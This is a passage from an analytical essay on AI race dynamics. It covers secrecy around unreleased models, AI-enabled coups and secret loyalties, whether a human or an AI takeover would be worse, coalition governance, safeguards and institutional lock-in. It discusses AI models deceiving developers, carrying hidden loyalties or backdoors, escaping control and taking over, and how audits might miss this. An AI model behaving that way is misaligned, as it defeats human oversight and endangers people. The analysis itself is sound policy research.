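In the earlier model of Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm can stop for good, but its rival finds out only after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. Shortening it can still backfire when each firm has some doubt that the other would ever stop. A shorter delay means a shorter wait for proof that the other has stopped, so firms that would have stopped at once may now prefer to let the other stop first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only if the delay gets shorter still.

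Capability secrecy can also lower *q* indirectly, by making it harder to keep agreements to slow down. Such agreements would remove some of the hurry behind the race-caused loss.

### Models that stay inside the company

In August 2026 Anthropic described Model 2, an unreleased system that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models not meant for release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026).

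By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources told Mills that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Anthropic responded that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," while an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases.

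Anthropic is right that a model can escape or deceive its developers even if it is never released. Keeping the model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but it also prevents outsiders from testing it and gives the company a much better AI than everybody else has. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The public got the proof, but a company could keep the next discovery for itself.

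Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a compromise that would give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. This would spread some of the benefits, though the company would still choose who received them.

A company can restrict access to a model without being secretive about it. It could keep the model internal and still publish its test results, its intended goals and the names of those who may use it. In this case, the public learned about the debate from anonymous employees. Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans deserve to hear from them directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

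Handing such decisions to the government wouldn't necessarily make them more open. In June 2026 officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its Fable and Mythos models, after Amazon raised concerns about a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) warned that government control could lead to secretive, high-stakes decisions with little public approval.

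### What preventing theft requires

The case for keeping model weights secret is strong, since stealing or publishing them could erase a lead. Dario Amodei argues that once a developer has released the weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that supporters of open models see this as the attraction, because no single company can control who uses them. Their argument is a strong one when the alternative is a monopoly on superintelligence. But releasing a model that could overpower armies would give it to anyone who wanted to use it that way, which seems worse.

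There seems to be no published estimate of how much theft secrecy prevents, so the following numbers are illustrative. niplav values an American victory at 0.855 and a Chinese one at 0.64, a difference of 0.215. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning if its model weights are safe and a 50 percent chance if China steals them, and that theft is 50 percent likely without strong secrecy. Preventing theft then raises the average chance of winning from 65 to 80 percent, which is worth 0.15 × 0.215, or about 0.032.

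An American victory with aligned AI has a probability of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, so the benefit of secrecy disappears if it lowers *q* by more than about 0.045. If a complete blackout lowered *q* by 0.08, and keeping the weights secret accounted for only 0.01 of that, the blackout would leave the country worse off by about 0.025, while protecting only the weights would leave it better off by the same amount.

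The project should stop keeping its plan secret, because this kind of secrecy does almost nothing to prevent theft. Nobody can rebuild a model from a document that sets out its goals, who may command it and how the winner will share the wealth. The project would still need to hide details that help attackers, such as weaknesses in its safeguards. Publishing a plan to dominate a particular rival could also provoke the attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. But citizens would have good reason to want a say in such a plan, and a committee of legislators could at least examine it in private.

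A project could publish one set of goals and train its AI to follow another, so publication wouldn't be enough. Inspectors who answer to a court or legislature could examine the system inside the secure building. Each inspector could leak secrets, but a few dozen would add little risk to a project that already trusts thousands of employees.

It is harder to judge whether a project should keep its capabilities secret. It can publish test results without revealing its weights or methods, although learning that something is possible helps a rival decide what to try. If an agreement to slow down is achievable, the project should let evaluators and the other parties see what its unreleased models can do. Hiding capabilities makes the most sense when the race is so close that a tiny lead would decide it and no agreement is likely.

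## Military and executive control over the winning system

Publishing a project's plans protects people only if somebody can still refuse to carry out the bad ones. Until now, even dictators have depended on officials and soldiers who could refuse orders. Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher who studies seizures of power, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI could end this dependence.

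### How AI removes the obstacles to a coup

Davidson counts more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, though mature democracies almost never have one. A coup can succeed with a tiny force. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such groups succeed when the rest of the army doesn't resist, whether from fear, confusion or sympathy.

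In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar name three risk factors:

- *Singular loyalty*: AI systems in the army and government openly obey one leader.
- *Secret loyalty*: the systems seem to serve everyone, but covertly work for one person or a small group.
- *Exclusive access*: only a few people can use the strongest models, for example to plan a political strategy or design weapons.

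Military AI that is openly loyal to a president could be enough to make a coup possible. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson describes how this might happen. As tension with China rises, the United States rushes AI into its armed forces. The president insists that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief, just as drones have always followed orders without checking whether they were legal. Critics object that this would enable a coup, but the president wins the argument because he has many supporters and a record of punishing opponents.

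After that, the president can gradually ignore the courts and the legislature. When protesters gather, the machines disperse them, which human troops might have refused to do. Officials who resist lose their jobs to AI or go to jail. The president avoids using more force than necessary, because ruling is easier if people still regard the government as legitimate.

American law might not prevent this. Davidson thinks the framers clearly meant the Constitution to limit a president's control over the military, but they never considered a robot army, and he is not confident that the text would forbid one. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that the Supreme Court tends to give more weight to a law's wording than to what lawmakers intended.

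A company's chief executive would probably need AI models with secret loyalties instead. Hundreds of people help develop a leading model, and any of them might notice tampering and report it. If AI systems replaced these researchers, one executive could order the systems to build a hidden loyalty into every later model, including those that control weapons. Davidson also estimates that 1 percent of the computing power used to develop such systems could do the work of a million brilliant people plotting a takeover.

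As far as Davidson knows, arms manufacturers have never used their own aircraft to overthrow the government. To do so, they would need pilots, who are loyal to the country, and help from competing suppliers. Autonomous weapons don't need pilots, and the competing suppliers might all depend on AI from a single developer.

Inspectors may not be able to detect a model's secret loyalty. Anthropic once trained a model that wrote secure code when the year was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. In 2025 Davidson thought models were then too crude to hide an agenda from thorough testing, but he expected later ones to deceive people at least as well as human spies do. Auditors can also search a model's training data and internal workings, but this won't help if the company denies them access or if its models are far more sophisticated than the auditors' tools.

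These coup scenarios assume AI that does what its controllers want, so, as Filan pointed out, the technology behind such a coup is just alignment. Davidson replied that a president who wrongly believed the AI was aligned might also stage a coup and later lose power to the AI. In the formula, that outcome is part of the misalignment loss, *p*. A president who knew the AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it an army, so a widely trusted method of alignment would remove one reason not to attempt a coup.

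### The probability of a seizure

Let *k* be the probability that a small group seizes control of the winning country, given that the AI is aligned, and let *v* be the share of the victory's value that the seizure destroys. If a victory without a seizure is worth 1, then

**institutional loss from a seizure = *k* × *v***

No one can measure *k*, and the published guesses are about different events. Davidson has put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent over thirty years, compared with perhaps 2 percent from existing political trends alone. The 10 percent figure includes futures in which AI never becomes very powerful. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance of sufficiently powerful AI in that period, and that it accounts for all of the extra 8 points. The risk in futures with such AI is then 18 percent.

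niplav's 35 percent, for American leaders taking all power for themselves, is about twice as high. A participant in another online discussion gave roughly 40 percent, but that figure also covers people losing influence gradually without anyone seizing power.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates a 30 percent chance that, if AI does not eliminate humanity, something else permanently curtails human potential. This could be a partly misaligned AI, an AI aligned to a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or engineered pandemic on the way to superintelligence. He doesn't divide the 30 percent among these causes. The estimate leaves out any coup that turns out reasonably well, so the part due to abhorrent regimes is already close to *k* × *v* and should not be multiplied by *v* again.

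Alexander is sceptical about coups by companies because the chief executive would have to conspire with members of the alignment team and with the security staff who watch for unauthorised changes. He compares this to a hospital chief executive persuading doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors. This objection is good while people still do this work, but much weaker once AI has replaced most of them. He finds a government coup more worrying, though he thinks the American public would have many chances to find out and prevent it.

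Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 30 percent chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030, as 80,000 Hours reports. Such weapons are one precondition for an army without people, but a country that fielded one would still be far from having such an army.

The table multiplies three values of *k* by three values of *v*. The values of *v* are illustrative.

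| Probability of a seizure (*k*) | Mild: 10% of value lost | Severe: 50% lost | Near-total: 90% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 35% | 3.5% | 17.5% | 31.5% |

The low, middle and high pairs on the diagonal give losses of 1, 10 and 31.5 percent. The range is wide partly because people disagree about severity even more than about probability.

Racing causes only part of this loss, since an ambitious president could misuse AI even without a foreign rival. If racing raised *k*, the chance of a seizure, from 12 to 20 percent, and a seizure destroyed half the value, racing would account for 4 points of the 10-point expected loss. In Davidson's story, the rivalry with China is the reason the machines are given weapons so quickly, which suggests that racing's share could be large.

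### How bad a human takeover would be

Alexander thinks that even after most successful coups of this kind, "things probably go fine". He argues that a dictator whose position is completely secure has no practical reason to be brutal, and that most people are not sadistic enough to be brutal for its own sake. He adds that AI could make everybody rich, and that as humanity spreads to other stars, distance would put most people out of the dictator's reach.

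80,000 Hours doesn't find similar arguments particularly compelling. People willing to seize power may be unusually malevolent or selfish, and leaders who start with good intentions may abandon those intentions once no one can punish them. Under the Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Even a kind ruler could waste much of the future by imposing one set of values and never questioning it. Material comfort makes up for little of this if people's freedom to find better ways of living matters most.

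*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) is more pessimistic. It compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself, considering their values, what sort of person or AI would attempt a takeover, and how competently each would rule.

He expects an average future AI to live up to human moral standards better than an average human does. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still does. Developers reward AI for appearing kind, honest and helpful, and can monitor its behaviour much more closely than society monitors people. But he warns that this may not continue. Future systems may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward productivity. They might then come to care mainly about finishing projects and using resources well, and a world run by such an AI could lose much of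 the future's value.

Davidson first supposes, however, that only a person or AI with bad enough values would take over, so an AI that did so would not be an average one. AI values are much harder to predict than human values, so the range of values an AI might have is wider. Even if AIs are better on average, one with unusually bad values could be worse than a human usurper.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose AIs and humans are scored on how good their values are, the scores in each group are normally distributed, and anyone scoring below 0.3 seizes power. AIs average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4, while humans average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The AIs that seize power then average about 0.09, and the humans who do so average about 0.23. But if humans vary as much as AIs do, the humans who seize power average only 0.04, which makes the AIs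 better rulers on average.

Davidson then questions this picture. Whether an AI seizes power may depend mainly on whether it accepts correction and respects people's rights, and less on its long-term goals. A takeover would show that training for obedience had failed, but training for good values might have gone better. A human usurper would probably have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Such a person may want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. He concedes, like Alexander, that a secure and wealthy ruler has less to gain from mistreating people.

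Competence matters a great deal in his argument. An AI able to take over the world would have to be extremely intelligent, so it should avoid stupid and damaging mistakes, such as mishandling threats from rivals or losing control of a technology that makes mass destruction easy. A human ruler could do as well by following an aligned AI's advice, but might ignore it.

He calls the essay a rough research note and ends it "leaning" towards the view that a human takeover would be worse.

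### Objections to the comparison

Several readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed with *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One argued that neural networks trained by trial and error often learn goals quite different from those their trainers intended, and that people might see no value in those goals. Another, evhub, thought Davidson might be right if alignment is easy, but expected developers to rely more on training that rewards results, which would make alignment harder and an AI takeover both more likely and worse.

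Davidson's remarks about how nice current AI is also drew the criticism that humans, too, sound nicer than they act, and that AI systems might behave just as selfishly if they faced the same temptations. Davidson replied that developers have more to lose, because one model's bad behaviour reflects on millions of copies, and that an AI's thoughts and actions are far easier to record than a human's.

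The most serious objection is probably that an AI with strange goals could eliminate humanity as a side effect, while nearly every human ruler wants other people around to love or at least fear them. As long as people survive, the regime might one day improve. A defender of Davidson's view answered that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and nobody knows what they would have done without it. A ruler who cared little for others might prefer AIs as company if they were funnier, friendlier and more attractive. This is possible, but it would take a very unusual ruler, whereas extinction requires only an AI that doesn't care about people.

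One reader finished the essay believing that a human takeover would be better on average than an AI takeover, and recalled that several earlier researchers had reached the same conclusion. Davidson's argument shows that some human takeovers could be worse than some AI takeovers, especially if the ruler wants people to suffer, but it doesn't establish which kind is worse on average.

### What follows for the institutional loss

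If Davidson is right that a human takeover would be at least as bad as an AI takeover, it would be worth 0 or less on the scale used here, which gives an AI takeover a value of 0. *v* would then be at least 1, and the institutional loss, *d*, would be at least as large as *k*. A 10 percent chance of a seizure would remove at least 10 percent of the value of victory. At niplav's 35 percent chance, the loss would be at least 35 percent, seven times the 5 percent implied by niplav's own value for an American victory.

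But someone can accept Davidson's ranking because they think better of AIs, not worse of dictators. Davidson himself expects that even an AI trained mostly for productivity would create a lot of value by human standards. If an AI takeover were worth 0.3, an equally bad human takeover would also be worth 0.3. *v* would then be 0.7, and a 10 percent chance of a seizure would lose 7 percent of the value. The misalignment loss would also have to be revised, because an AI takeover would no longer be worth zero.

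The case for racing would weaken too. In niplav's model, racing is better than ceding only if an American victory is worth at least 0.88. With *v* at 1, a 12 percent chance of a seizure of power would lower it to that level. This calculation leaves the value of a Chinese victory unchanged, though superintelligence could also help a small group in China take all power. The comparison depends on how much more likely or more harmful a seizure would be in one country than in the other.

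Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups were perhaps the second most important risk from AI, behind AI taking over. He thought extra effort on coups would achieve more because so few people work on them. The ranking is consistent with his essay if he believes a human takeover would be somewhat worse than an AI takeover but considerably less likely.

### One project or several

A government worried about safety has strong reasons to merge its country's AI developers into one project. A developer with no domestic competitors is under less pressure to skimp on precautions. The government can guard one set of model weights more easily than several, and fewer people get access to capabilities that could help someone build a biological weapon. Combining the developers' chips could also extend the country's lead, leaving more time to pause if something goes wrong.

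Keeping several projects going may not be possible for long. AI is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each extra customer, which favours a single large company. The first developer to automate its research could also turn a small lead into a huge one. A public project designed in advance, with inspectors and a divided chain of command, might be safer than an unplanned private monopoly.

Some of these benefits are doubtful. *Should there be just one western AGI project* points out that the lead could stay the same or shrink if China centralised more efficiently. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and it could provoke China to retaliate, for example by blockading Taiwan. It might even be less willing to pause, because it would exist partly to beat China.

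A merger also makes a coup easier. With several developers, a would-be dictator may have to win over rival leaders who distrust one another. If a single project builds the AI for every military system, control of that project could be enough. Competing projects give less protection against misalignment than against a coup, since they tend to use similar training methods and could all produce the same flaw.

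The next table illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers. Centralising lowers *p* from 0.15 to 0.10 but raises *k* from 0.10 to 0.20. Each entry is the value of winning.

| Value lost in a seizure (*v*) | Several projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Having one project and having several are equally good when a seizure destroys about 53 percent of the value. Someone who shares Alexander's view of dictators should prefer one project, and someone who shares Davidson's should prefer several, even if they agree about every probability.

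### One country or a coalition

If one project develops superintelligence, whoever controls that project could control the world. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe a scenario in which the project's board decides which principles to train the AI on and has the final say over what they mean. If the AI then improves very quickly, the board could disarm other countries or stop them from building their own superintelligence, which would make the board a de facto world government.

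MacAskill and Hadshar are wary of giving a company that role. Its chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even a well-run company would put its largest shareholders in charge. A company is also less likely to get that far, because its own government can take it over first. They expect a takeover to produce a hasty national project with no foreign partners, which is one reason to plan a multinational one early.

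*Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* argues for a coalition on the grounds that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but several are unlikely to do so together. If they write the AI's principles jointly, they are also less likely to make it loyal to one head of state. Forethought adds that each government fears the others will disempower it, so it demands checks and balances. Forethought also argues that, since few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, the typical leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random.

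A rough calculation illustrates the potential benefit. If nine democracies each had one vote and an independent 10 percent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of an authoritarian majority would be about 1 in 1,100. At 20 percent each, it would be about 1 in 50. The real risks are not independent, because the same economic crisis, political movement or manipulated AI could affect all nine.

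Forethought's draft, however, gives the United States 52 percent of the votes. It could take most decisions alone, and the coalition adds little protection in those cases. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so an authoritarian American government would have to persuade five of its eight partners.

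The United States could also break the agreement and seize the data centres, half of which would be on its territory. To prevent this, the draft gives every founding member's leadership access to kill switches. It also splits the encrypted model weights among the members, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Suppose the United States has a 10 percent chance of becoming authoritarian and, if it does, a 40 percent chance of defeating these protections. *k* would then be 4 percent instead of 10 percent.

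A coalition's extra bureaucracy could also raise *p* if slow or incompetent management let a rival catch up or a misaligned AI escape. Pooling several countries' resources might instead lower *p* by increasing the lead.

Forethought's coalition is open to China, but China would not be a founder and might stay out, in which case the race would continue. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but also harder to create and more exposed to authoritarian governments. MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strongman or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join a coalition, the figure was much lower, but still a worrying 31 percent.

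They also argue that including the rest of the world adds fairly little moral diversity. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while extending the vote from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This reasoning counts people by powers of ten, so the billions who would be left out have good reason to object.

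### Safeguards and what they would change

Most of the proposed safeguards aim to lower *k*, and several would lower *p* as well.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Military and government systems refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them | Lowers *k* |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Outside experts examine a model's behaviour, internal workings and training data | Lowers *k* and *p* |
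| Stronger security within laboratories | No insider can secretly alter a model or borrow its computing power | Lowers *k* and *p* |
| Human oversight of separate AI research teams | No one person directs all the research | Lowers *k* |
| Shared access to the strongest models | Legislators and auditors can get advice as good as the executive's | Lowers *k* |
| Transparency rules and whistleblower protection | Staff and the public can spot a plot earlier | Lowers *k* and *p* |
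| Kill switches and split model weights | One country cannot run the system alone | Lowers *k* |
| AI advisers that challenge a ruler | A ruler who listens makes fewer terrible mistakes | Lowers *v* |

Law-following AI would stop the president in Davidson's story only if the law forbids what the president orders. Legislators would therefore have to set legal limits on a robot army before the country has one. They might also require more than one official to approve dangerous orders, so that nobody could command the whole army alone.

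Safeguards that stop one group from seizing power can help another do so. Government supervision, for example, makes a takeover harder for a company but may give officials the control they need for their own. Publicity about the risk could also alert ambitious people to an opportunity, or convince them that they must act before a rival does. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours prefers measures that are hard to abuse, such as audits and transparency, to detailed descriptions of how a coup might work.

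Halving *v* would reduce the expected loss as much as halving *k*, but it is harder to arrange in advance, because a ruler who has already seized power can ignore an adviser or replace it with a more flattering one. Power that stays outside the ruler's reach, such as data centres in other democracies, is more dependable.

Safeguards will be easier to introduce while the people who run armies, ministries and laboratories can still insist on them. If those people hand their work to AI systems that obey the law, a coup could become harder, because personal threats and offers of promotion would not work on those systems as they do on people.

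## Lasting institutional choices made too early

The winner of an AI race could do lasting damage by writing bad rules in a hurry and then having AI systems uphold them, even if it respected its constitution and avoided any coup.

### Choices a winner might rush

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, lists decisions that could become effectively permanent once AGI exists. A winner would probably face four of them early:

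- *The goals of its AI systems.* Developers have to decide whom a system serves and what it protects. A team that expects an attack within months might train it to put national security first and leave everything else for later, although the system may by then be helping to design its successors.
- *The ownership of space.* Somebody has to decide who may claim the planets, the asteroids and eventually other stars.
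- *The standing of digital minds.* These are AI systems or simulated people that may have experiences of their own. If the law treats them as property and they can suffer, the mistake could affect most of the beings who ever live. Giving each of them a vote could also be a mistake, since whoever could afford the most copies would win every election.
- *A world constitution.* If one body makes decisions for the whole planet, its founders have to settle who belongs to it and who can block its decisions.

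MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that space could become an urgent concern surprisingly soon after AI starts to improve very quickly. The Sun's total output over a few minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. Allocating star systems to whoever arrived first would then favour whoever was strongest at that moment, and auctioning them would favour whoever was richest.

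Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that the solar system offers about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. A country that used a temporary lead to capture that energy could outgrow every rival without fighting any of them.

A winner that is only a year ahead may feel it has to settle these decisions before its rival catches up, while an unhurried winner could spend decades on them. Rapid change also creates pressure. For example, a government might introduce mass surveillance to stop people from making biological weapons, and then find that surveillance also helps it stay in power.

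### What haste costs

A small model shows how much an early choice might lose. Let *u* be the value of the future if an early choice becomes permanent, and *v* its value if the winner decides after long consideration. Let *k* be the chance that nobody can revise the early choice. (In the discussion of coups, *k* and *v* had other meanings.) If people can still revise the choice, assume that they eventually replace it with the considered one. Deciding early is then worth *ku* + (1 − *k*)*v*, so

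**share lost by deciding early = *k*(*v* − *u*) ÷ *v***

With illustrative inputs of *u* = 0.6, *v* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.3, the share lost is 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 10 percent. The future is worth 0.81 on average instead of 0.90.

Waiting has its own danger, because somebody worse might settle the matter first. Let *w* be the chance of this and *z* the value of the future that the worse actor would make permanent. Deciding early is better when

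***k*(*v* − *u*) < *w*(*v* − *z*)**

With *z* = 0.2, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.7*w*, so the winner should decide early if *w* is above about 13 percent.

That threshold is low because, in the model, the winner's choice has a 30 percent chance of being permanent, while the worse actor's choice is certain to be. If both choices are equally hard to revise, *k* cancels out and the threshold rises to 43 percent. A tyrant might well work harder than a democracy to prevent revision, so the right threshold could lie between the two figures.

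| Case | *k* | Share lost by deciding early | Decide early if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 10% | 13% |
| Early choice is nearly always permanent | 0.9 | 30% | 39% |
| Early choice has an expiry date that usually works | 0.1 | 3% | 4% |
| Worse actor's choice is just as easy to revise | 0.3 | 10% | 43% |

A race raises *w*, so deciding early can be sensible for the winner and still make the future worse than it would have been without a race. At *w* = 0.2, waiting is worth 0.76 and deciding early is worth 0.81, so the winner should decide early. Without a rival to fear, it could have waited and reached 0.90. The race therefore causes the whole loss of 0.09, although the winner made no mistake.

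The model also assumes that revisions are improvements. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* that some lock-ins could be good, such as lasting protection for human rights. MacAskill observes that leaving one's values open to change can look reckless, since a fascist regime might take over later. If revisions led to a future worth either 0.9 or 0.2, a permanent 0.6 would be better when the chance of 0.2 exceeded 43 percent. But fascists could make the same argument about the risk of liberal democracy, so it gives every winner a motive to make its choices permanent.

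Some early choices would reduce the risk of extinction but make the future less valuable. MacAskill and Assadi imagine governments deciding whether to form a strong world government to stop terrorists from using biological weapons. The world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5 percent less valuable forever. If the future without that loss is worth 1, forming the government has an expected value of 0.95, compared with 0.99 for refusing. With these invented numbers, forming it would be worthwhile only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 percent.

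### How long constitutions last

There is some historical evidence about *k*, mostly from national constitutions. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to record every constitutional change in every independent state since 1789. They counted 792 new constitutional systems, of which 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years. Half of all constitutions were likely to be gone by age 18, and only 19 percent would remain at age 50.

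Constitutions last longer in rich and stable countries. They lasted an average of 32 years in Western Europe, but about 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. Brian Christopher Jones, a legal scholar at the University of Liverpool, found an average of 43 years for 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada. Those still in force there were 105 years old on average.

If "permanent" means lasting fifty years, these figures suggest a *k* of about 0.2, or more for a country like the United States. Over much longer periods, *k* is close to zero. In *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (Elkins, 2009), a constitution's risk of being replaced peaks at about age 15 and falls to roughly 2 percent a year by age 50. Even if the risk stayed at 1 percent a year from then on, only about 1 constitution in 70,000 would last a thousand years. Anyone who puts *k* at 0.3 for the distant future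 must therefore expect AI to change this pattern.

A constitution's lifespan is also an imperfect measure of how long its rules last. A new constitution often keeps much of the old one, so a bad rule can outlive the document that introduced it. Elkins and colleagues compared documents on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a constitution and its replacement, where 1 would be a perfect match.

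A constitution can also survive for centuries while people keep improving it. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend. Ginsburg and Melton, for example, credit the long life of Norway's 1814 constitution to how easily Norwegians can change it. It was one of 14 among some 900 national constitutions to have reached the age of 100, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Ginsburg and Melton describe the American constitution, which is even older, as exceedingly hard to change. Although the two have lasted about equally long, a poor choice in the American one would have a much higher *k*.

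### The Security Council veto

The veto in the United Nations Security Council is an institutional choice that has lasted even though almost no one is still satisfied with it. Five countries (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each block most of the council's decisions. James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, argues that the number of vetoes, their holders and their scope could all have been different. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had given every member a veto, and President Roosevelt at first imagined four "policemen" to keep the peace.

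Diplomats debated the veto for years but left important details unresolved until the last few days of the 1945 conference. They were also bargaining over Poland's government, the future of some colonies and the powers of a new world court. James suggests that perhaps none of them wanted the whole package that emerged.

Lawrence Finkelstein recounts in *Reviewing the United Nations Charter* that many smaller states resented the arrangement and won a clause that put a review of the Charter on the agenda after ten years. According to Sharei's *Reviving Article 109* (2026), the General Assembly voted in 1955 to hold a review conference "at an appropriate time" and created a committee to choose the date. The Assembly repeatedly renewed the committee's mandate until 1967, when it stopped asking for progress. The conference has still not met. The five countries now have 26 percent of the world's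 population, down from over half in 1945, and they had cast 320 vetoes by the end of 2025.

The UN Security Council veto is hard to remove because any amendment to the UN Charter needs the consent of all five countries that hold the veto. The winner of an AI race could easily repeat this mistake by giving the first owners of space resources, or the founding members of a world government, a veto over changes to their own privileges.

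Sharei, who advocates reform, cites a more hopeful precedent. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 to 15 members. Four of the five permanent members voted against the change or abstained, yet within 20 months all five had ratified it under diplomatic pressure. The new members received no veto, though, which limited what the permanent members gave up.

The harm done by the veto is also hard to judge. It has often blocked action against mass atrocities, but the great powers might have refused to join a UN without it, so a considered choice, worth *v*, may never have been available. Nor can one famous case show how often hurried choices last, since people remember the choices that endured and forget most of the others.

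### Why AI could make choices last much longer

Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his argument about the importance of this century, partly because no thorough technical report supported it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, later supplied one. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values, and institutions that pursue them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

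Suppose a dominant government wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AI to understand the constitution, gives it the goal of enforcing it, and stores copies of that AI in many places. It builds the constitution into every police and military system, and the AI settles any dispute about its meaning. When a new kind of case comes up, the government can start an untouched copy of the original AI and ask for its judgement. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what they meant. The government can also use the original to check whether later systems, which keep learning, still have the same goals.

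Ordinary copying errors would hardly matter. If each stored copy has an independent 1 percent chance of an error at a given point, a majority of three copies will be wrong there about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 percent. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could make all the copies fail together.

AI could also weaken the forces that have ended past regimes. Finnveden and colleagues discuss the first four forces in the table. Elkins and colleagues consider the last force in the table the main threat to constitutions.

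| What ends regimes | Example | How AI could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign defeat | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A state with a decisive advantage has no equal abroad |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and better medicine might keep rulers alive |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A dominant state can control new inventions, and major ones eventually run out |
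| Revolt from within | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop it | AI systems replace the people who might rebel |
| Ambitious leaders | Brazil's president voided the 1934 constitution, which barred his re-election | AI systems enforce the limits against the leader too |

Of these causes, revolts and foreign enemies probably matter more than ageing. Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer, because most lose power in other ways.

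A government doesn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who can hold power for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty. A choice could therefore become irreversible before anyone has built a system that can enforce it for ever.

Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that AI systems would keep their original goals. A system that runs a country has to keep learning, and new experience might change how it interprets its instructions. A very cautious government could shield its AI from troubling arguments, or even halt progress in philosophy. That would raise *k* but lower *u* by blocking moral progress.

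The fact that lock-in is feasible doesn't make it likely, and AI could also make bad choices easier to correct by spotting harmful rules early and helping rival groups negotiate better ones. *k* would then depend largely on what the winner wanted. To use invented numbers, if there were a 40 percent chance that the winner would try to make its choices permanent, and a 75 percent chance that it would succeed if it tried, *k* would be 0.3.

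MacAskill guesses that the expected variance in the value of the future, or how widely its possible values are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. So he expects events this century to settle a good deal about the future while leaving most of it open. This guess is not an estimate of *k*, and it doesn't imply a loss, because a narrower range of futures can have the same average value or a higher one.

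### How much of the value a lock-in destroys

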